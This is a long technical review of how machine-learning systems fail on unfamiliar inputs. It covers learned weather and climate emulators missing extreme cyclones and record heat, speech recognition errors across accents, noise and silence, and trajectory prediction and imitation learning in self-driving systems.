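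The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset and started every forecast from 51 slightly different states. Both versions trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. The version trained without them predicted the storms' tracks about as accurately, but its forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in its training data.

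A weather model trained without strong storms could dangerously underestimate one, as forecasts of Hurricane Lee show. Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in one day in 2023. When the training data included strong storms, almost all the forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. When those storms were left out, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster would have seen a moderate Category 3 storm and had no indication that the forecasts were wrong.

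The model's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these were much less useful than strong tropical cyclones from another ocean. Storms outside the tropics get their energy in a different way, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. When Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast strengthening in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data.

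An event with no precedent in a region can therefore still resemble events in the model's training data. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the researchers reached the same conclusion about the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which had no local precedent.

All the versions had similar average scores for global and tropical weather. Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). If a model's squared error doubled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, its global average would rise by only about 0.5%.

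### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on real records from 2020. They counted a record wherever a 2020 value was more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these come from neighbouring cells in the same event, which were counted separately.

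In ordinary weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost all forecast lengths, and the results for 2018 were similar. The learned models predicted too few records, and they underestimated how hot the heat records were and how cold the cold records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme training values.

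Some of this one-sidedness comes from the blurring described in the previous section, since all three models learn to give a single forecast by minimising squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The best forecast by that measure is 40. When the record is broken, that forecast is 2 degrees too low. On the other days, which are twice as common, it is 1 degree too high on average, so the overall bias is zero.

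But this can't explain the cyclone results. Sun and colleagues trained every version of FourCastNet the same way, so the much larger shortfall in the version trained without strong storms must come from the missing data. It probably doesn't fully explain the advantage of HRES either. If HRES picked one of the three temperatures at random, it would predict the right number of records, but it would still be 2 degrees too low on average when a record was set.

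A fairer comparison uses probabilistic forecasts, which give many possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also tested the physical ensemble after a standard statistical correction. Their main measure for whether a record would fall was the Brier score, the average of

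(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows how much each forecast lowered this score three days ahead, how often a record exceeded every member of the ensemble, and how many records occurred for every 100 that the probabilities implied.

| Forecast | Reduction in Brier score | Records above every member | Records per 100 expected |
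|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | baseline | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 97 |

The uncorrected physical ensemble predicted too few records and the corrected one too many, while both learned models were close to the right number. This changes the conclusion about heat, but the result depends partly on which data are used as the reference. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational analyses, on which developers had fine-tuned both learned models. These analyses contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but the two share only 317,268. Against ERA5, the learned models' advantage was much smaller, and the physical ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some forecast lengths. Against 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, by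 7–19%.

The study covers one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out problems with extrapolation. A local heat record may also resemble hotter weather the model has seen elsewhere, so predicting one is a milder test than removing every strong cyclone from the training data.

Even probabilistic models can underestimate a cyclone's peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the physical ensemble did. But FGN underestimated peak winds, and the physical ensemble was closer to the reference. ERA5, FGN's main training data, also underestimates these winds, so some of the error may come from the data rather than from a failure to extrapolate.

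*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall, but worse for the rare cyclones that turn suddenly.

### Warmer oceans

Climate emulators face a larger shift, because people want to use them for climates that nobody has observed. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares eight learned models of the atmosphere. Each simulates 1979–2024 from observed sea-surface temperatures, then repeats the simulation with the sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer everywhere. The warmer simulations can't be checked against observations, but physical models give a plausible range.

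*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned models generally warmed too little and failed to warm land more than sea. Two of them, ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle, cooled the air near the ground over much of the world's land. Yet under present conditions, the learned models had smaller biases than the physical ones. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls reproducing the historical climate a necessary but insufficient test.

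Disagreement between learned models gave only a weak warning of failure. Across five learned models, the variance in land temperature rose from 0.73 to 1.42 squared degrees when the sea surface was 2 degrees warmer. That was still below the variance of 2.18 across five physical models in the present climate. Models trained on the same data can agree because they make the same mistake.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, trace a similar failure to a shortcut in the training data. Over recent decades, sea-surface temperature and carbon dioxide rose together. Suppose an emulator predicts

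change in air temperature = a × (ocean warming) + b × (CO₂ signal)

and the two inputs were always equal in training. Any a and b that add up to 1 then fit equally well. If air near the ground really follows the ocean, a should be close to 1. An emulator that learned a = 0.25 and b = 0.75 would warm by only 1 degree when the ocean warmed by 4 and carbon dioxide stayed the same. ACE2-SHiELD, an earlier emulator, made this kind of error. With carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, it warmed by only about 0.3 degrees between 1980 and 2020, even though it received the true, rising ocean temperatures.

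ACE2-SHiELD imitates a physical model called SHiELD, so Clark and colleagues could use SHiELD to generate the missing combinations of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide. They ran nine five-year simulations in which the ocean warmed by 1 degree a year while carbon dioxide jumped at random every 30 days. They then trained a new emulator on a mixture of these and older runs. In a test with the ocean 4 degrees warmer, the new emulator's temperature response differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 degrees (root mean square). A version trained on the same amount of data without the random jumps did much worse.

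The new emulator roughly matched two earlier ones on the tests where those did well, using about 25% fewer training samples than either. But about 500 years into one of four 1,000-year runs, the global temperature abruptly rose by 1.6 degrees in about eight years.

Simulators can be tested more easily on a change of season. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained 336 networks to calculate small-scale processes such as clouds, each on data from one season, and tested them on the others. They divided each error by the error of a network trained on the test season, to avoid mistaking a hard-to-predict season for a failure to generalise. This ratio tended to be higher when the training and test seasons were less alike, in every region and for every type of network. In a separate experiment on rainfall, networks that generalised better across seasons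 also generalised better across 40 years of climate change in three of four regions.

### Which remedies work?

Running the simulator under the missing conditions and adding the results to the training data has the strongest support, from both Clark's emulator and the cyclone experiment. It is less clear whether a program can find those conditions by itself. Active learning runs the simulator where the surrogate is most uncertain, so it works only if the surrogate's uncertainty reliably indicates its errors. FourCastNet's forecasts of Hurricane Lee gave no warning of their errors. Clark and colleagues chose their runs by physical reasoning, so their success doesn't show that automatic selection would work outside the training range.

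Researchers can also create extreme events deliberately. Rare-event sampling concentrates computation on simulations heading towards an extreme, and Sun and colleagues suggest adding the resulting storms to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Producing such storms doesn't yet show that training on them improves forecasts.

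Forcing an emulator to conserve energy made no consistent difference in Clark's test with a 4-degree warmer ocean. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, the constraint helped slow an unrealistically fast response, but only the new training runs brought the timing into line with SHiELD's. In the cyclone study, FourCastNet broke a basic balance between wind and pressure whether or not it had trained on strong storms, so this fault can't explain why only one version failed.

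**Hybrid models.** NeuralGCM calculates large-scale airflow from physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes:

rate of change = (physical equations) + (network's correction)

Chen, Leung and colleagues tested NeuralGCM with oceans 1 to 4 degrees warmer in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026). Its global changes in temperature and rainfall were similar to those of physical models, although its upper atmosphere responded differently. This is an advantage over emulators that cool the land, but an earlier study found that NeuralGCM departed from physical expectations at 4 degrees. NeuralGCM also has no input for greenhouse gases (*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator*, 2025), so it can't simulate their direct effects.

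Building more physics into a model can make it more robust but less accurate. In a test on sunlight and heat radiation at the ground, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that a physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters was the most robust when the season changed but the least accurate within the season it was fitted to. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies was more robust than the other networks and more accurate than the formula.

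Probabilistic forecasting has clearly improved predictions of record heat, but these predictions still underestimate cyclone winds. Combining separately trained models in an ensemble doesn't help when they all make the same error, as happened in tests with warmer oceans.

A Gaussian process can fit a new noiseless run without losing its fit to the old ones. Neural surrogates can forget old runs when trained on new ones, so developers usually train on both. Clark and colleagues did this when they trained their new emulator from scratch, and it kept the earlier models' skills while gaining new ones. But an update can't correct errors in the simulator that supplies the runs. The new emulator inherits SHiELD's biases, and there are no observations of a world 4 degrees warmer to correct them.

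## Why does speech recognition fail for some speakers and settings?

Speech recognition systems make more errors when the sound, pronunciation or vocabulary of a recording differs from their training data. They tend to leave words out when there is noise and to write the wrong words when the dialect is unfamiliar, and they can write sentences nobody said when there is silence. People can check a transcript by listening to the recording.

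### From sound to text

Whisper, an open model that OpenAI released in 2022, works in three stages, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*:

1. The program measures the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands. It does this for a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of audio become 3,000 lists of 80 numbers, called audio features.
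2. A network called the encoder turns the features into vectors that represent the speech sounds in context.
3. A second network, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time. Like a language model, it bases the probability of each possible next token on the text so far, but it also uses the encoder's vectors.

The decoder learns from its training transcripts which wordings are likely. This helps it choose between words that sound alike, but it can also override the sound. Older systems calculated the two influences separately, and their arithmetic is still a useful approximation:

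odds of a word = (odds from the sound) × (odds from the wording)

Suppose a caller says "Tarek". The sound favours "Tarek" over "Derek" by 4 to 1, but "Derek" is 20 times as likely in the training text. The odds of "Tarek" are then 4 to 20, or 1 to 5, so the system writes "Derek". If the line is so noisy that the sound favours neither name, the odds fall to 1 to 20.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which compares the system's text with a reference transcript:

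WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / (words in the reference)

Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the blue folder to Maria before noon tomorrow", and the system writes "please send the new blue holder to Maria noon tomorrow". It has substituted "holder" for "folder", deleted "before" and inserted "new", so the word error rate (WER) is 3/10, or 30%. The WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions.

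Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally, although some matter far more than others. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test on 300 workplace recordings that contain 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two models had a WER near 10%, but one preserved 87.31% of the values and the other 78.81%.

Formatting also affects the measured word error rate (WER). If the reference says "7" and the system writes "seven", a strict comparison counts an error. Researchers usually convert both texts to a common form first. This conversion lowered Whisper's WER by up to half on several datasets. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) found published WERs from 3.8% to 45.0% and attributed the range mostly to differences in test recordings and text conversion.

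### Noise, telephones and whispering

Noise adds energy to the audio features, and echo spreads each sound into later windows. An ordinary telephone line removes most of the high frequencies that distinguish "s" from "f". All three leave even a good encoder with less information about what was said.

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested 11 current speech recognition systems in October and November 2026. Their company makes dictation software and is developing its own model. One test used audiobook sentences replayed in a room with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, which accounts for most of its high error rate on this test.

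Systems that do equally well in a quiet room can differ greatly on whispered speech, which lacks the vibration of the vocal cords. On one speaker's English recorded in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had a word error rate (WER) of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered messages, the figures were 34.7% and 8.8%. In a larger test, 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Zoom's WER rose from 0.9% to 25.0%, while GPT-Live-Transcribe's rose only from 1.3% to 2.1%.

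Speech can also be lost before it reaches the model. Many apps use a voice activity detector, a small program that identifies which parts of the audio contain speech. When Mansoor and colleagues used a common detector to remove audio it classified as silent, Whisper's word error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. A developer who saw only the final text might try to retrain the model instead of fixing the detector.

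### Accents, age and speech impairments

An accent changes how words sound, so it mainly affects the encoder. Lai, van Hell and Lipski traced half of one system's vowel errors on Southern speakers to a regional vowel shift, according to a summary of their study of Appalachian English in the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026). *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that substitutions made up 83–87% of the errors of the top three systems in a competition on Chinese dialects.

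An accent can also cause an error in the decoder's first step, when Whisper predicts which language it will write. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper identified the language correctly for 100% of English recordings with a Midwestern American accent but only 61.4% of those with a Malaysian accent.

A speaker's age has a large effect on recognition accuracy. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model trained on children's speech. Its word error rate was 5% for speakers aged 12 and over, 10–11% for ages 5 to 11, and 31% for ages 3 and 4. Among adults, the company Speechmatics found the highest error rates in its oldest group, aged 60 to 81.

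Speech impairments can change both the sounds of speech and their timing. Speech recognition systems often have higher error rates for people with these impairments, as *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026) notes. Hesitations are a problem even in ordinary speech. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words.

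### Names, mixed languages and overlapping voices

New names and technical terms mainly affect the decoder, as in the "Tarek" example. In Mansoor and colleagues' English recordings, Deepgram's system correctly transcribed 81.4% of name words and 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of 10,776 words, so this gap added about 0.2 percentage points to the system's WER.

Speech recognition can fail when a recording includes a language that the system isn't set to recognize. Mansoor and colleagues joined English clips to clips in other languages and set the systems to English only. Gemini, Deepgram and their own installation of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of the recordings, compared with 33–46% when both languages were selected. GPT-Live-Transcribe lost one of the two languages in only 6–7% of recordings, whatever the setting. Whisper sometimes translated the other language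 into English, probably because its training data included 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English text. In these recordings, the speaker changed along with the language, after a short pause. People often switch languages in the middle of a sentence, which may be harder to transcribe.

When two people talk at once, their sounds combine in the audio features, but an ordinary decoder writes a single stream of text. If each person says ten words and the system transcribes one person perfectly and omits the other, the word error rate (WER) is 50%.

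### Have the dialect gaps closed?

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. For Black men it was above 40%, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

To find the cause of the gap, Koenecke and colleagues checked whether the Black speakers used more words missing from the systems' vocabularies, and found that they didn't, according to *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022). They also compared identical phrases spoken by both groups. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the gap was equally large for these phrases, which suggests that the cause lies in the part of the system that processes sound.

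*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) retested four of the five companies on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The table shows each group's WER, using the study's names for the groups (the Yakama are a Native American people).

| System | Caucasian American | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
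| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

The average gap in word error rate (WER) between Black and white speakers was 5 percentage points, compared with 16 in 2020. The two studies used different recordings, so the gaps can't be used to measure how much the systems improved. The choice of system also matters, since Amazon's WER for every group was lower than Apple's for white speakers.

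In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models released between 2021 and 2025 on the same eight sets of recordings to see whether the gap between accents had changed over time. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it grew again with the latest releases.

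This is good evidence that larger training sets don't automatically remove accent gaps. But the comparison uses the worst accent in each set, so the typical gap is smaller. Also, most of the models were not successive versions of one product. The largest setback, a rise of 65 points for one accent, was between a version of Whisper and MMS. Few developers would have replaced one with the other for English, because Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages.

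### Do high scores mean robustness?

Radford and colleagues developed Whisper to make speech recognition more robust. For years, researchers had compared systems on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They found that models trained on LibriSpeech could match or beat a person on that collection but made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet, came much closer to human accuracy on those other recordings, without any training on the test collections. Two systems with the same LibriSpeech score could therefore perform very differently on other speech.

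The main public comparison of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems is now the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which had results for 86 systems as of March 2026. On short English recordings, the best average word error rate was 5.42%, and Whisper large-v3 had 7.44%. On long recordings, the best average was 7.32%.

These averages are a poor guide to how well systems recognize other accents, because the public test sets consist mainly of North American and British English, as *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) points out. They also leave out some other conditions, such as whispering. Zoom Scribe came second on short recordings, but its live version left out 23% of the words in the 107-speaker whispering test.

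In May 2026, the hosts of the Open ASR Leaderboard added recordings of American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The recordings are private, so developers can't train on them directly. The default ranking still excludes them. The site reports only combined scores for American and non-American accents, to discourage tuning to any one accent. In November, the hosts added Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026).

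### Text that nobody said

When the sound is weak or absent, the encoder's vectors contain little information about words, and the decoder can instead produce phrases that were common in its training text. Whisper can output a marker for "no speech", but it often outputs a sentence instead. When Mansoor and colleagues tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1 on ten clips without speech, it produced text for all of them, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching."

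In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they described violence. Zolkepli (2026) recounts in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that these errors were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

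Zolkepli measured how often several versions of Whisper write words when there is no speech. The table's last column covers a Malaysian version of the turbo model, whose developers added recordings without speech to its training data.

| | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper turbo | Malaysian turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written on near-silence | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Words written on music | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
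| Words written on other sounds | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| WER on clear English | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| WER on speech in noise | 34.5% | 36.1% | 58.7% |

The Malaysian version invented far less text, but it also omitted real speech. It recovered only 41.1% of short phrases that someone had said, compared with 69.8% for the model it came from. Zolkepli argues that training on silence alone teaches a model to write less on any audio. He therefore fine-tuned Whisper on both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. In the best version, the share of near-silent recordings on which the model wrote words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and recovery of real phrases rose to 82.7%. It still wrote words on 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

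Other studies report different rates for the same model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of inputs without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88%. Editing the encoder's internal states cut that rate to 27.33% with little loss of accuracy on speech. The rates depend on which sounds are tested, how long they are and whether a lone full stop counts as text.

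In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), the newer models Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR also wrote text for 25–29% of noise recordings, compared with 4.5% for a system trained to recognise uncertain sound. OpenAI's newer streaming version of Whisper wrote nothing for Mansoor and colleagues' ten clips, but that is too few to establish a low rate.

A filter can delete common hallucinated phrases after transcription, using a list like the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). But a simple filter would also delete "thank you" when a speaker actually said it.

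### Which remedies work?

More varied training data can reduce errors. DrivenData's model for children, trained on a large new collection of child speech, made roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. Broader training can slightly reduce accuracy, though. When NVIDIA expanded its Parakeet model from English to 25 languages, its average English word error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. Radford and colleagues found no such loss in sufficiently large models.

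*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a classifier to find African American English in existing recordings, then fine-tuned a recogniser on it. The word error rate for that dialect fell by a relative 7.7%, and the gap to mainstream American English shrank by a relative 38.9%. The second percentage is larger because the gap is smaller than the error rate itself. For example, if the error rates were 10% for African American English and 8% for mainstream American English, lowering only the first to 9.2% would remove about 40% of the gap.

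Fine-tuning can also cause severe forgetting. Another Malaysian version of Whisper had a WER of 3.5% on clear English, better than the 4.5% of the model it came from. But in a test of 58 languages, the character error rate on a typical language rose from 9.7% to 105%, which testing only on English would have missed.

Separate add-ons for each accent are a promising alternative. *Beyond WER* cites a study in which they did better than fine-tuning the whole model or training one shared add-on. However, this approach requires knowing the speaker's accent. Removing accent information from the model is less promising because in *ACES* (2026) this sometimes widened the gap between speakers.

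**Vocabulary hints.** Some systems let a user list expected names, and then raise the odds of those names. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds of "Tarek" by 10 changes them from 1:5 to 2:1, and the system writes the right name. Multiplying by 100 would be too much. If the next caller said "Derek", and the sound favoured that name 4 to 1, the odds of "Tarek" would be (1/4) × (1/20) × 100, or 1.25 to 1, and the system would write the wrong name. Deepgram accepts such a list, but Mansoor and colleagues tested it without one, so their ten-point gap for names does not show how much hints would help.

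Whisper can use the text it has just transcribed as context for the next 30 seconds of audio, which helps with ambiguous words but can also carry an error forward. A program can instead adapt a copy of the model to one recording by lowering the entropy of its predictions, as Tent does with images, and then discard the copy so that one speaker's errors don't affect the next. But like Tent, this method can reinforce errors the model is already confident in, such as invented phrases.

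### Missing data, poor recordings or inconsistent transcripts?

Poor recordings probably don't explain most of the accent gap. The interviews in Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study came from two collections, so differences in recording quality could have contributed to the gap, even when comparing identical phrases. But Metzger and colleagues also used the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same passage and the recording procedure controls the noise level and the distance to the microphone. The average gap there was still at least 9 points, although many researchers made the recordings and their quality varied somewhat.

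The choice of reference transcript can change a score by several points. Mansoor and colleagues scored the same English output against the script the speaker was meant to read and against a record of what the speaker actually said, including repeats and self-corrections. Gemini's WER was 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against the record. With a setting that removes hesitations, the figures were 3.9% and 4.6%, respectively. By comparison, the top ten systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 were only 0.63 points apart.

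For some languages, the effect is much larger. Meta's system transcribed 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in the script used for Hindi, and all 17 had a WER of at least 50%. The two languages sound similar, so many of those words may have been right apart from the script. On Emirati Arabic, every system had a WER of about 49–62% with default settings. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of these errors may be correct words that the reference spells differently.

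Adding missing data improved recognition of African American English and children's speech, which is the best evidence that the lack of data matters. But it closed less than half of the gap for African American English, and 3- and 4-year-olds still had a WER six times that of the oldest children. The youngest children's pronunciation may vary too much for the amount of data now available.

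## Why do self-driving systems fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Self-driving systems sometimes misread unfamiliar surroundings, but in several of the best-documented failures, the car detected what was in front of it and a design rule or remote helper then led it to do the wrong thing. Driving errors are also harder to contain than transcription errors, because each one changes what the car encounters next.

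### Perception, prediction and planning

Many driving systems have three main parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of lanes, signals and road users. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed.

An end-to-end system instead trains one network to plan a path from sensor data, so the gradient from a driving error can adjust every layer. The network can use details that a list of objects would leave out, but engineers find it harder to trace a mistake to its source. In a system with separate parts, updating one part changes the inputs to the next, which causes a distribution shift for the later part even if nothing on the road has changed.

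Bad weather, darkness and faulty sensors mainly impair perception. Fog lowers the contrast of distant cars, raindrops reflect some of the lidar's pulses, and cameras collect little light at night. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues added simulated fog, snow, blur, electronic noise and other damage to three collections of photographs, one of which showed city streets. The scores of standard object detectors fell to 30–60% of their scores on the clean pictures. Training on stylised copies of the pictures improved the results substantially.

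More training data can help a self-driving system recognize a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar, but not one whom glare has wiped out of the image. A different kind of sensor might detect that pedestrian. If a camera and a radar each miss one car in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same car only once in 10,000. If heavy rain causes misses in both, they miss the same car more often.

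### Testing prediction on unusual scenes

Prediction suffers when the road or the behaviour of other road users is unlike the training data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, measured this with about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's public driving data. They held back an unusual 15% of the scenes for testing and used the rest for training and validation. All the scenes came from one collection, so the format and quality of the data stayed the same. They chose the test scenes in three ways:

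- **Background road users.** Human annotators had marked which road users affected the car's behaviour. The test scenes were those with the most road users that did not, and the researchers deleted these from the scenes. Ideally, this should leave a prediction unchanged.
- **Danger.** The test scenes had the highest scores for risk to the car, for example because several vehicles were about to cross its path.
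- **Road layout.** A program grouped the maps by structure and held back the most distinctive groups. These contained mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

Each model predicted six possible paths. The table shows the average distance in metres, at the end of the forecast, between the true position and the closest of the six predictions, first on familiar scenes and then on the test scenes. The simple network receives only the car's own past movement, without a map or information about other road users.

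| Model | Background road users | Danger | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 11.36 → 12.76 | 10.96 → 11.29 | 8.04 → 7.68 |
| AutoBot | 2.63 → 3.34 | 2.76 → 3.35 | 2.53 → 3.46 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 → 5.45 | 3.83 → 4.14 | 3.88 → 4.56 |
| Wayformer | 2.43 → 2.94 | 2.11 → 2.36 | 2.72 → 2.93 |
| MTR | 3.24 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.52 | 3.24 → 3.49 |

With a random split of the scenes instead, the average error rose by less than 1%. The road-layout test gives the clearest evidence that unfamiliarity worsens performance. Four of the five models did 8–37% worse on the held-back roads, but the simple network did slightly better, so those roads were probably not harder in themselves. In the danger test, the held-back scenes may be harder even for a model trained on similar ones.

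A model can also have a small distance error and still predict paths that pass dangerously close to other road users. On average, the danger test raised the final distance error less than the other two tests did, but it raised the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path by 26%. Wayformer had the smallest distance error on the dangerous scenes, but it predicted such near-collisions in 6.6% of them, compared with 5.3% for the simple network and 3.2% for AutoBot.

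Navarro and colleagues combine their measurements into two robustness scores. For each measure of error, they calculate

score = √[(reference error / model error on familiar scenes) × (reference error / model error on test scenes)]

and average the results over five measures. For the "quality" score, the reference is the simple network. For "stability", it is the same model trained and tested on the random split. Wayformer had the best quality score and AutoBot the worst stability score, and the two rankings were almost the reverse of each other.

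A stability score near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a model coped with the shift. With the random split, Wayformer's distance errors were 2.31 metres on familiar scenes and 2.33 metres on test scenes. In the danger test, they were 2.11 and 2.36 metres, a rise of 11% between familiar and test scenes. Its stability on this measure was still √[(2.31/2.11) × (2.33/2.36)], or about 1.04, because taking the dangerous scenes out of the familiar set made that set easier, and the lower error there offset the higher error on test scenes.

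Each model had only one training run per test, so small differences in the results may be due to chance. The tests held out road layouts rather than whole cities, and the data had no labels for weather or time of day.

### Why copying good drivers isn't enough

A planner can learn by imitation, through supervised training on what human drivers did in each situation. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. A small steering error takes the planner into a situation that no driver showed it, where its next error is likely to be larger. Wibowo and colleagues point out that a learned policy can reach situations its data barely cover even when the environment hasn't changed. Learned simulators have a similar problem in long rollouts.

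In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved how badly a planner's mistakes can compound. Suppose a planner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations human drivers meet, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. Over T steps, its total penalty can exceed the human driver's by an amount that grows as εT². If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the excess would be only about εT.

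With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the two terms are 1,000 and 1. The first is a worst-case limit, and here it allows for every step being bad. A simple model gives a more realistic idea of the growth. If the car never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of about 368 of the 1,000 steps in trouble. Over 100 steps, the average is about 5, so a drive ten times as long has roughly 75 times as many bad steps.

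DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, trains the planner on the situations that it causes itself:

1. Train a planner on recordings of an expert driver.
2. Let the planner drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

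This can bring the excess cost close to εT if the expert can recover quickly from the planner's mistakes. If each mistake leads to up to 20 bad steps before the car recovers, the figure in the example is about 20 instead of 1. DAgger resembles on-policy training of language models. Letting an unfinished planner make mistakes on a public road is dangerous, but developers can run it in simulation or with a safety driver who takes over.

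### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

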